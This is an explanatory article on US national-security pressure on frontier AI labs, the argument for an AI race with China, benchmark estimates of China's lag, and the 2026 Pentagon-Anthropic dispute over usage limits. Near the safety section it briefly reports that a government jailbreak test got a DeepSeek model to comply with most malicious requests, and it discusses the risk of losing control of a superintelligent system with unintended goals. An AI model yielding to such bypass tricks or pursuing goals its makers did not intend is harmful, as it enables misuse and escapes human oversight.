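# US government pressure on frontier AI labs and the national-security case for an AI race with China

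## How advanced AI became a national-security matter in the United States

A handful of private companies, known as frontier labs, build the most capable AI systems in the United States. The federal government depends on them for a technology it now regards as central to military and economic power. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini); Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. Since about 2021, officials of both parties have increasingly treated progress in AI as a matter of national power and defence, with China as the rival. This view affects what agencies ask of the labs and what the labs can ask for in return.

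### Training, compute and model weights

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers. The numbers start out nearly random. In training, engineers run enormous amounts of text, code and images through the model while software gradually adjusts the numbers until the model predicts this material well. The finished numbers are called the model weights. Using the trained model to answer a question or write software takes far less computation per request than training did, but the total becomes very large when millions of people use it every day. Training and running a model both need compute, meaning specialised chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity that powers them.

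Weights and compute present different security problems. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without paying to train it, so officials worry about hackers and disloyal employees. Chips are physical goods that only a few factories can make, so a government can try to control where they go. A rival without the weights or the best chips can still try distillation, which means training its own model on another model's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities.

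Almost all frontier AI is in private hands, which is unusual for a technology with military uses. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), President Joe Biden noted that national-security institutions had pioneered radar, satellite navigation and nuclear propulsion, but that the recent shift in AI had occurred "mostly outside of Government". The government is mainly a customer for frontier AI, and sometimes a regulator.

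### The agencies that deal with the labs

The National Security Council (NSC) coordinates foreign and defence policy from the White House. Its staff help turn a president's wishes into instructions for the agencies that, unlike the NSC, buy AI models and issue licences.

The largest of those customers is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It wants frontier models for analysis, planning and combat, and it can reward a lab with contracts or take them away. The intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), want models to sift the material they collect. They also watch foreign AI projects and can warn a lab that someone is trying to steal from it.

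Two offices in the Commerce Department matter to the labs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, which forbid sending a technology abroad or require a government licence to do so. Its decisions affect where American companies can put their chips and what their Chinese competitors can buy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute under Biden, tests AI models, including for abilities that would help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. This testing began as voluntary, and labs that want government expertise on subjects such as biological weapons have reason to cooperate.

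The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, which have supercomputers and nuclear-weapons expertise. It wants AI for science, and it can offer AI labs research partnerships and help with sites and power for data centers. In November 2025, President Donald Trump gave the department a leading part in the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up research with AI. His order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) reproduces, opens with the statement that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI.

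### From the 2021 commission to "Winning the Race"

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that the country was not ready to compete with China in AI and called for much more public funding. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (2026), the law scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein note that the commission wanted $32 billion for non-defence AI research by fiscal year 2026, and that actual investment has been about a tenth of that. They also cite a think tank's estimate that companies invest roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, a federal scheme that gives academics access to compute. That estimate exaggerates the gap, since the scheme is a small part of federal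 research spending. The commission's warning was widely accepted, but the funding it wanted did not follow, and the government came to rely on the companies that were investing in AI.

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These were the first broad controls of their kind, and they made computing power a matter of national-security policy.

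In 2023, national security was not yet the dominant theme in Washington. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) said irresponsible use of AI could lead to fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and, last on the list, risks to national security. The order also called for a separate memorandum on national security, which Biden signed on October 24, 2024, as National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). The memorandum runs to nearly 40 pages, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

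Biden warned that the United States "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not use AI with "responsible speed". The White House made admitting skilled foreign researchers a national-security priority and told agencies to bring them into the country faster. The president's chief of staff was to coordinate work on speeding up permits for data centers, power lines and clean power generation. Military and intelligence agencies were to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned new computing facilities.

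The security instructions covered both theft and accidents. The intelligence director's office had 180 days to identify weak points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways a foreign power could disrupt it. The committee that reviews foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would reveal how American companies train their models. The AI Safety Institute became the labs' main contact for voluntary testing, before and after a model's release, for risks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "system autonomy", while the Energy Department handled testing for nuclear risks.

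Biden's advisers considered it almost certain that foreign states would try to acquire American AI advances and use them for their own security goals, and their answer was to protect the labs. The memorandum also set the goal of American leadership in building international norms, because success would depend on that as well as on having the best technology. This goal has since largely dropped out of federal policy.

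When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked the 2023 order and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance" (quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*). He gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan. The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on July 23, 2025 (text in AGORA's policy database, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

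Unlike earlier policy, America's AI Action Plan called for speed without qualification. It asked agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to limit AI funding to states whose own rules might make the money less effective. It proposed exempting many data centers from full environmental review, opening federal land to them and connecting new power plants to the grid as quickly as possible, on the grounds that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China built out its grid. It also called for the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively".

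Security remained a large part of the document. The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CAISI were to help labs guard against hackers and insiders. CAISI was also to work with developers to evaluate whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The strategic argument for these evaluations was that, if American models are ahead, their dangers show what adversaries will soon have. The document also acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes the model hard to trust in combat, and proposed a military research project on that problem.

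The plan's measures toward rivals are much more specific than the parts of Biden's memorandum on foreign spying. Intelligence agencies were to collect and share information on foreign frontier projects. CAISI was to check Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to look for backdoors in foreign AI systems. Commerce was to explore ways to verify where exported chips are, and to control more of the components in chipmaking machines. American diplomats were to press allies to adopt the same rules.

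The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted faster construction, protection from spies, and voluntary tests, and both held that the country must keep its lead. They differed over what should restrain the effort. Biden set human rights and safety conditions on the uses of AI and sought international rules, while Trump's advisers treated much domestic regulation, and many international efforts, as obstacles to winning.

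On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. That is a fair account of the change in emphasis, but it overstates the break, since Biden had also wanted speed and the new memorandum still requires testing and human accountability. The same month, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in which he praised the industry's freedom from "overly burdensome regulation" but acknowledged that advanced AI also brings new national-security concerns. Frazier and Rozenshtein had observed in May that the administration, which had long seen government testing as a threat to American dominance, was beginning, inconsistently,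 to see it as a means to dominance.

### Why federal documents say "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers. The order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

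For now, the new term means the same as the old one. The order uses the definition of AI in existing law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set. An email filter would arguably qualify. Researchers and companies use the single word "superintelligence" for a still hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. But when the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance in December for companies that "develop, deploy, or use SI", it meant companies that use AI of any sort.

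Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both the old and new terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments, sometimes on the same page. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Quotations from before the federal order, and many from after it, use "AI". The choice of term does not indicate how capable a system is.

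Two new federal bodies have confusingly similar names. On October 4, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a White House "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal AI policy. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Trump announced the group days after lab leaders had signed a voluntary accord on safety at the White House. It has concentrated on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026). The Justice Department has a separate Super Intelligence Task Force, which handles enforcement and serves as the department's link to Clayton's group,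 according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026). The Justice Department's task force worked on the December guidance. The choice of an intelligence chief to lead the coordinating group is a fair sign of how far the national-security framing of AI has spread since 2021.

### What each side offers and wants

In simple terms, the government offers the labs contracts, electricity, permits and protection from rivals, and in return it wants access to the best models, quick development and delivery, and loyalty.

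Contracts are the most direct part of the offer. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum. Measures like those in the Action Plan provide power and permits. The government also protects the labs by holding back Chinese competitors with export controls and by having security agencies help the labs defend themselves. In NSPM-11 the White House told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to offer "willing" companies threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint exercises and support against distillation.

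In return, the same memorandum calls for military and intelligence staff to get the most advanced models "without delay" and from several suppliers, so that their tools are not weaker than the public's. In the Action Plan, Trump's advisers also wanted access to compute, through agreements giving the Pentagon priority use of private data centers in a national emergency. Frazier and Rozenshtein focus on access to information. They point out that labs do not always disclose what their internal models can do, which leaves officials unsure how capable the most advanced models are. They propose a quarterly survey of the labs under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president certain powers over industry for national defense.

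Loyalty is the hardest term to define. Under the Action Plan it is political, in that agencies should buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". NSPM-11 is concerned with control. Companies must not be able to switch off, degrade or materially alter a system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also commits national-security agencies not to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. A company that repeatedly acts against these policies can lose its contracts, including its work as a subcontractor. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year when national security requires them, because the government may still need the products of a company it is punishing.

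## The argument that the United States must stay ahead of China

Officials who want to speed up American AI, and the labs that ask them for help, mostly rely on one argument. It has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will decide who has military and economic power.
2. A country that gets ahead early will stay ahead or pull further away.
3. China is pursuing the same goal.
4. The world is safer if the United States leads.

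A person can accept some of these premises and doubt others. Someone might think that AI will transform warfare, for example, but doubt that a three-month lead matters much. Each premise also has a modest and a sweeping form, and people often defend the sweeping form with evidence for the modest one.

### Where the argument comes from

Eric Schmidt's commission made an early version of this argument in 2021. The newer version is about AI that could match or surpass people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He urged the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead, partly for safety. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", he wrote in a passage that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes and criticises. He argued that the country could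 "cash in" part of its lead, use the time to make AI safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret during World War II. Trump launched the more modest Genesis Mission a year after the recommendation, and private labs still build the frontier models.

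The fullest statement of this argument by a lab is Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, which describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the US government has stopped Chinese labs from obtaining American chips and copying American models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing. In the second, the government has left open the loopholes that let Chinese labs do both, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China compensates for its slightly weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

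Anthropic asked policymakers to tighten export controls, act against distillation and promote American AI abroad. In January the House had already voted 369 to 22 to extend the controls to remote access (renting chips in foreign data centers), but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic made these requests.

Anthropic is also uneasy about the word "race", though it still uses it. It says the word can give the false impression of "a finish line" after which one side has won for good, and prefers to describe an ongoing contest for advantage. If that is right, reaching some level of AI a few months early does not justify unlimited sacrifice, because the other side will get there too. The important questions are then whether the United States can keep a lead and how it uses that lead.

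### AI and national power

The best evidence that AI affects national power comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker could use the same ability to break into computer systems. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws.

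Anthropic gives other military examples, such as the Chinese army's use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It expects governments to deploy new capabilities of this kind within weeks. It also expects AI to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would produce leads in other fields.

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that overall technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Economic growth might follow if resources allowed it.

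Critics doubt that good ideas turn into power so quickly, because armies still have to buy new equipment and factories have to make it. Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle, since a state that can still destroy its rival's cities is hard to coerce, however good the rival's models are. Some analysts worry that very advanced AI could remove an enemy's deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missiles, or by stopping every missile it fires. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countries could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

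Anthropic considers the quality of models the most important front in the competition, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster across its economy and security services. The modest form of the premise is well supported, because AI already changes what states can do in cyberspace, and this is reason enough for a government to care who has the best models. The claim that AI will decide the balance of power is a forecast about systems that do not yet exist and how fast armies and industries can adopt them.

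### Whether an early lead lasts

Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, is the main reason to think a small lead could become decisive. Labs already use their models to write code and help with research. A better model speeds up this work, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds it up again.

If AI made research ten times faster, a lab three months behind another on the same path would lack as much progress as labs now make in two and a half years. The lead would still be three months, but the slower lab's models would be much weaker by comparison than they would be with the same lead today.

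For the lead in months to grow as well, the leader has to move faster than the follower later does at the same stage. Anthropic thinks the United States could do this because it has far more compute. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Labs with more chips can run more experiments and discover more ways to improve their models, and this advantage compounds as the models take over more of the research.

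Using AI to speed up AI research might not give the leading country a lasting advantage. Progress may get harder as the easy improvements run out, in which case AI assistance might only keep research moving at its old speed while the follower catches up. The philosopher David Thorstad is among those who reject the idea of runaway self-improvement. The follower could also steal a model's weights and with them the leader's gains from self-improvement, and some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

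Recent data are inconclusive. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on an index of general ability maintained by the research group Epoch AI, scoring higher than the trend had predicted. The result is consistent with AI speeding up AI research, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point. It also provides little evidence about China, whose labs could speed up too.

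Money may matter as much as any technical feedback loop. Nathan Lambert, in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), sees the long-term outcome as more a question of economics than of ability. Labs that sell access to their models can potentially train on user feedback, and revenue attracts the investment that pays for the next model. Chinese labs are at a disadvantage here. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, one of the strongest Chinese labs, launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it lacked the compute to serve them.

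The main dispute over Anthropic's forecast is why Chinese labs have not fallen far behind despite having so much less compute. Anthropic acknowledges their talent but attributes their progress mostly to smuggled chips, remote access and distillation. If Anthropic is right, closing these channels would give the United States a long lead. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution think tank in Washington, told a House committee in April that distillation was a serious problem but could improve models only to a limited extent. He credited Chinese labs with real innovations, recognised by American researchers, in making models run on less compute. He also warned that export controls are slowing China now but may speed up the development of its chip industry in the longer run.

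Anthropic says it "may be possible" to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but gives no calculation for the figure. Such a lead would be unusual. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to about the end of 2025, and never by more than 14.

### How large the lead is

Most people who measure the lead use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. They take the best Chinese model's score and find the date when an American model first reached it. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, did this with a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. His *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares proprietary models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Open-weight models are a rough stand-in for China because the best of them are Chinese.

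Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model was about as good as Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By December 3 the best open-weight score had not improved, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability and has a separate index for cybersecurity, which Barry used in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has models attack simulated computer networks, most recently for its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on 17 benchmarks, eight of which are private, meaning developers cannot see the questions.

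| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best Chinese open-weight model and proprietary models, general ability | 93 days (64 at release) |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to about end of 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
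| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months; broadly unchanged in December |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Open-weight and closed models, 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The estimates differ partly because analysts choose different dates. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users on October 23, before it published the weights (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Counting from that date would reduce Raschka's 64 days to 52. Scores also jump from one release to the next, so two models seldom have exactly the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that comparing a Chinese model with the nearest American model above or below it overstates or understates the gap, and prefers to fit smooth lines through both countries' scores.

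The choice of test matters more. Developers can tune a model, knowingly or not, to do well on public benchmarks, which probably explains much of the difference between scores on public and private tests. Chinese models also seem weaker at cyberattacks than in general. This matters because cyberattacks are central to the national-security argument.

Percentages are the least informative measure, because two models can score similarly on an easy test and very differently on a hard one. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent. But in a July test of cyberattack ability by the US and UK governments, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top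 American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

Converting points into months is also awkward. The average gap on Epoch AI's general index has been eight points since January. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, eight points would equal about seven months, but Epoch measured a gap of four months.

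The US lead is roughly three to seven months for publicly available models, but none of these comparisons include the labs' internal models. Raschka notes that the proprietary labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the real lead could be longer, although Chinese labs may hold models back too. Based on the public figures, late 2026 looks more like the scenario Anthropic warned about, with Chinese models "only a few months behind", than the one it hopes for.

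### What China wants

Anthropic presents China as a determined competitor. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, its military builds its plans around AI, and China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded labs near the frontier. These facts are not seriously disputed, but it is harder to tell whether Beijing is racing to build superintelligence.

Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology throughout the economy and are not trying to achieve AGI. Through their main program, the AI Plus initiative, they aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. Robots are another priority, since China already makes many of the parts, and the Chinese company Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chinese labs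 put much of their effort into models that are cheap to run, and many give the weights away so that developers around the world will build on them.

The United States also leads in spending. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years. At the time of Chan's testimony, four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

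However, it is hard to infer Beijing's aims from this behaviour. Chinese labs cannot get enough advanced chips, so they would have to concentrate on efficiency and adoption even if their government wanted superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the pattern to industry constraints as well as policy. Chan notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about reaching AGI. He also describes China's drive to make its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like", so Beijing can mount an all-out national effort when it wants to.

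Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance at Cambridge, goes furthest in rejecting the premise. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) he concluded that US-associated actors had "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly places the real race to AGI among companies based mostly in the United States. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The US government has even allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in an all-out race.

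The public evidence favours Chan's account. China is competing hard for technological leadership, but there is little sign that its government has organised that effort around superintelligence. The phrase "almost entirely" may still be too strong. NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, and Chinese officials would presumably not announce a secret program.

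Much of the American argument would still hold if this finding is right. If Chinese companies get within months of the frontier for commercial reasons, their government can still use the models. The finding matters more for the choice of policy. If China is not racing now, an American push to go faster might convince it to start, as Rendall and colleagues fear. An agreement to develop AI more slowly would also be easier to reach with a government that had not staked its future on being first.

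### Whether an American lead is safer

Anthropic wants democracies to lead in AI mainly for political reasons. Repressive governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse. AI could do much of that work instead. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition with biometric data and surveillance of communications. Anthropic expects better models to make such systems cheaper and more widespread. It also thinks that whoever builds the most advanced AI will have the most influence over its rules.

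Another argument for staying ahead is that Chinese labs are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, used a common trick for getting around a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. The comparison comes from a government competing with China, and the DeepSeek model is now old, but Anthropic reports that a Moonshot model tested in 2026 also refused dangerous requests much less often than American ones. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, users can also remove its safeguards.

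Another argument is that a large lead leaves time for caution, a relationship that theorists have modelled formally. Anthropic says that when rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects them to go best when the United States is well ahead.

Rendall and colleagues think that trying to win would be more dangerous than this argument suggests. The United States might lose. A race could also lead to war, since each side would be unsure of the other's strength and afraid of falling behind. Tension over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, adds to this risk. Developers on either side might also lose control of a system more capable than they are. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system would pursue the goals its makers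 intended, and an American superintelligence with the wrong goals would be no safer for Americans than a Chinese one.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the power that makes superintelligence seem worth racing for also makes the race dangerous. If superintelligence would give one country overwhelming power, China has a strong motive to stop the United States from getting it, by force if necessary. The same power would make a loss of control catastrophic, and it would be dangerous in the hands of an American president who wanted to rule without limits. War is perhaps the least certain of these dangers. Rendall and colleagues accept that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that attacking a nuclear-armed country over its data centers would be extraordinarily risky.

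Much depends on how the leading country uses its lead. Aschenbrenner's plan was to give up some of it for safety at the right moment, which would be very difficult for a government that treats any narrowing of the gap as a defeat. Trump's 2025 Action Plan is a mixed sign of US willingness to do this. It called for government tests of frontier models for national-security risks and for research into why models behave as they do, but its main aim was to win the race. Rendall and colleagues would rather start with joint safety research, so that whichever country wins is more likely to know how to control what it has built.

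A lead of a few months has one modest benefit, whether or not anyone wins the race. AISI treats the gap as advance notice of when dangerous abilities will become available without safeguards, and defenders can use that time to repair software. They need the time. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

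### Who profits from the argument

The labs that warn about China also compete with Chinese companies for customers. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison, and Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on a free model from Alibaba. Each measure Anthropic requested would help its business. Tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would weaken its Chinese competitors, and a campaign to export American AI would bring it customers.

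Other companies use similar language. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Krywko reported that Dean Ball of OpenAI, which keeps the weights of its best models private, described a world dominated by open-weight models as a "dystopian hellscape". The threat of losing to China is useful to any company that wants lighter regulation or quicker permits. Rendall and colleagues compare the labs to earlier interest groups that had inside knowledge and exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit. But chipmakers such as Nvidia have reason to play down the danger of selling to China, because they lose customers there when the government tightens export controls.

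The labs' commercial interest doesn't refute the argument, but it is a reason to check their claims. Epoch AI and AISI can test how far behind Chinese models are. Outsiders have a harder time establishing how much of China's progress comes from distillation, because the labs hold most of the evidence. Anthropic's hope of a 12 to 24 month lead depends heavily on the answer. Claims from China need checking too. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials and state media call export controls futile in order to influence American policy, and a state newspaper's report of a 3 percent gap could serve the same purpose.

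## How the Pentagon and other agencies put pressure on AI companies

A federal agency generally cannot order a private lab to hand over a model. The agency's power comes mostly from being a large customer, and from laws meant to keep saboteurs out of government systems and to secure supplies in an emergency. In early 2026 the Pentagon used or threatened to use most of these powers against Anthropic, which had refused to give the armed forces unrestricted use of its Claude models.

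| Means | Legal basis | What triggers it | What it can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The government's ordinary power to buy | A new or renegotiated contract | Make federal business depend on accepting the terms | The company can refuse |
| Suspension or debarment | Federal procurement rules | Fraud, serious breach of contract or a similar cause | Bar a company from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years | The company can contest it; agencies may not use it as punishment |
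| Supply-chain designation, 2010 law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national-security system | Exclude a supplier from those systems | Pentagon only; milder measures must be unavailable |
| Supply-chain designation, 2018 law | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Risk that a supplier will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product | Exclude a supplier from an agency's purchases, including as a subcontractor | Advance notice unless the case is urgent; court review |
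| Priority order | Defense Production Act of 1950 | The president considers an order necessary for national defence | Make a company accept the order and fill it first | Companies can usually refuse orders for things they do not supply |

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same maximum value that summer.

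Anthropic's customers must accept a usage policy. The military version allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

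In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the request general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. The Pentagon had published a guide to acquiring rights in military AI systems only five months earlier. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) describes the Pentagon's strategy after the dispute as conflicted.

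Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough for use in weapons, where a mistake could be grave. Better models might remove the objection to weapons, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

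Michael's strongest evidence that the limits could interfere with an operation came from a meeting on December 4, 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

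### Hegseth's ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

On February 24 Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, while using the Act implied that the military could not do without it.

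Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Trump used its power to prioritize government orders in 2020 to get ventilators from General Motors. Other parts of the act let the government collect information from companies and pay them to expand production. Biden used the information power in 2023 to require labs to report their largest training runs, a requirement that ended when Trump revoked Biden's executive order. Frazier and Rozenshtein's proposed survey of the labs would use the same power.

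It is unclear whether the act could have forced Anthropic to drop its limits. Commerce Department rules normally let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell Claude for autonomous weapons on any terms, and the Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same product under a different contract. An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests would have gone much further, because it would have required Anthropic to make something new. Hegseth never invoked the act, so no court has decided the question.

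### Exclusion from federal business

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day, before the deadline passed, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation and banned every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

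Agencies obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury removed the company's models within a week.

The Pentagon could have taken the milder step of ending its agreement with Anthropic and buying from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, contrasted these ordinary procurement channels with the rarely used law that the Pentagon chose.

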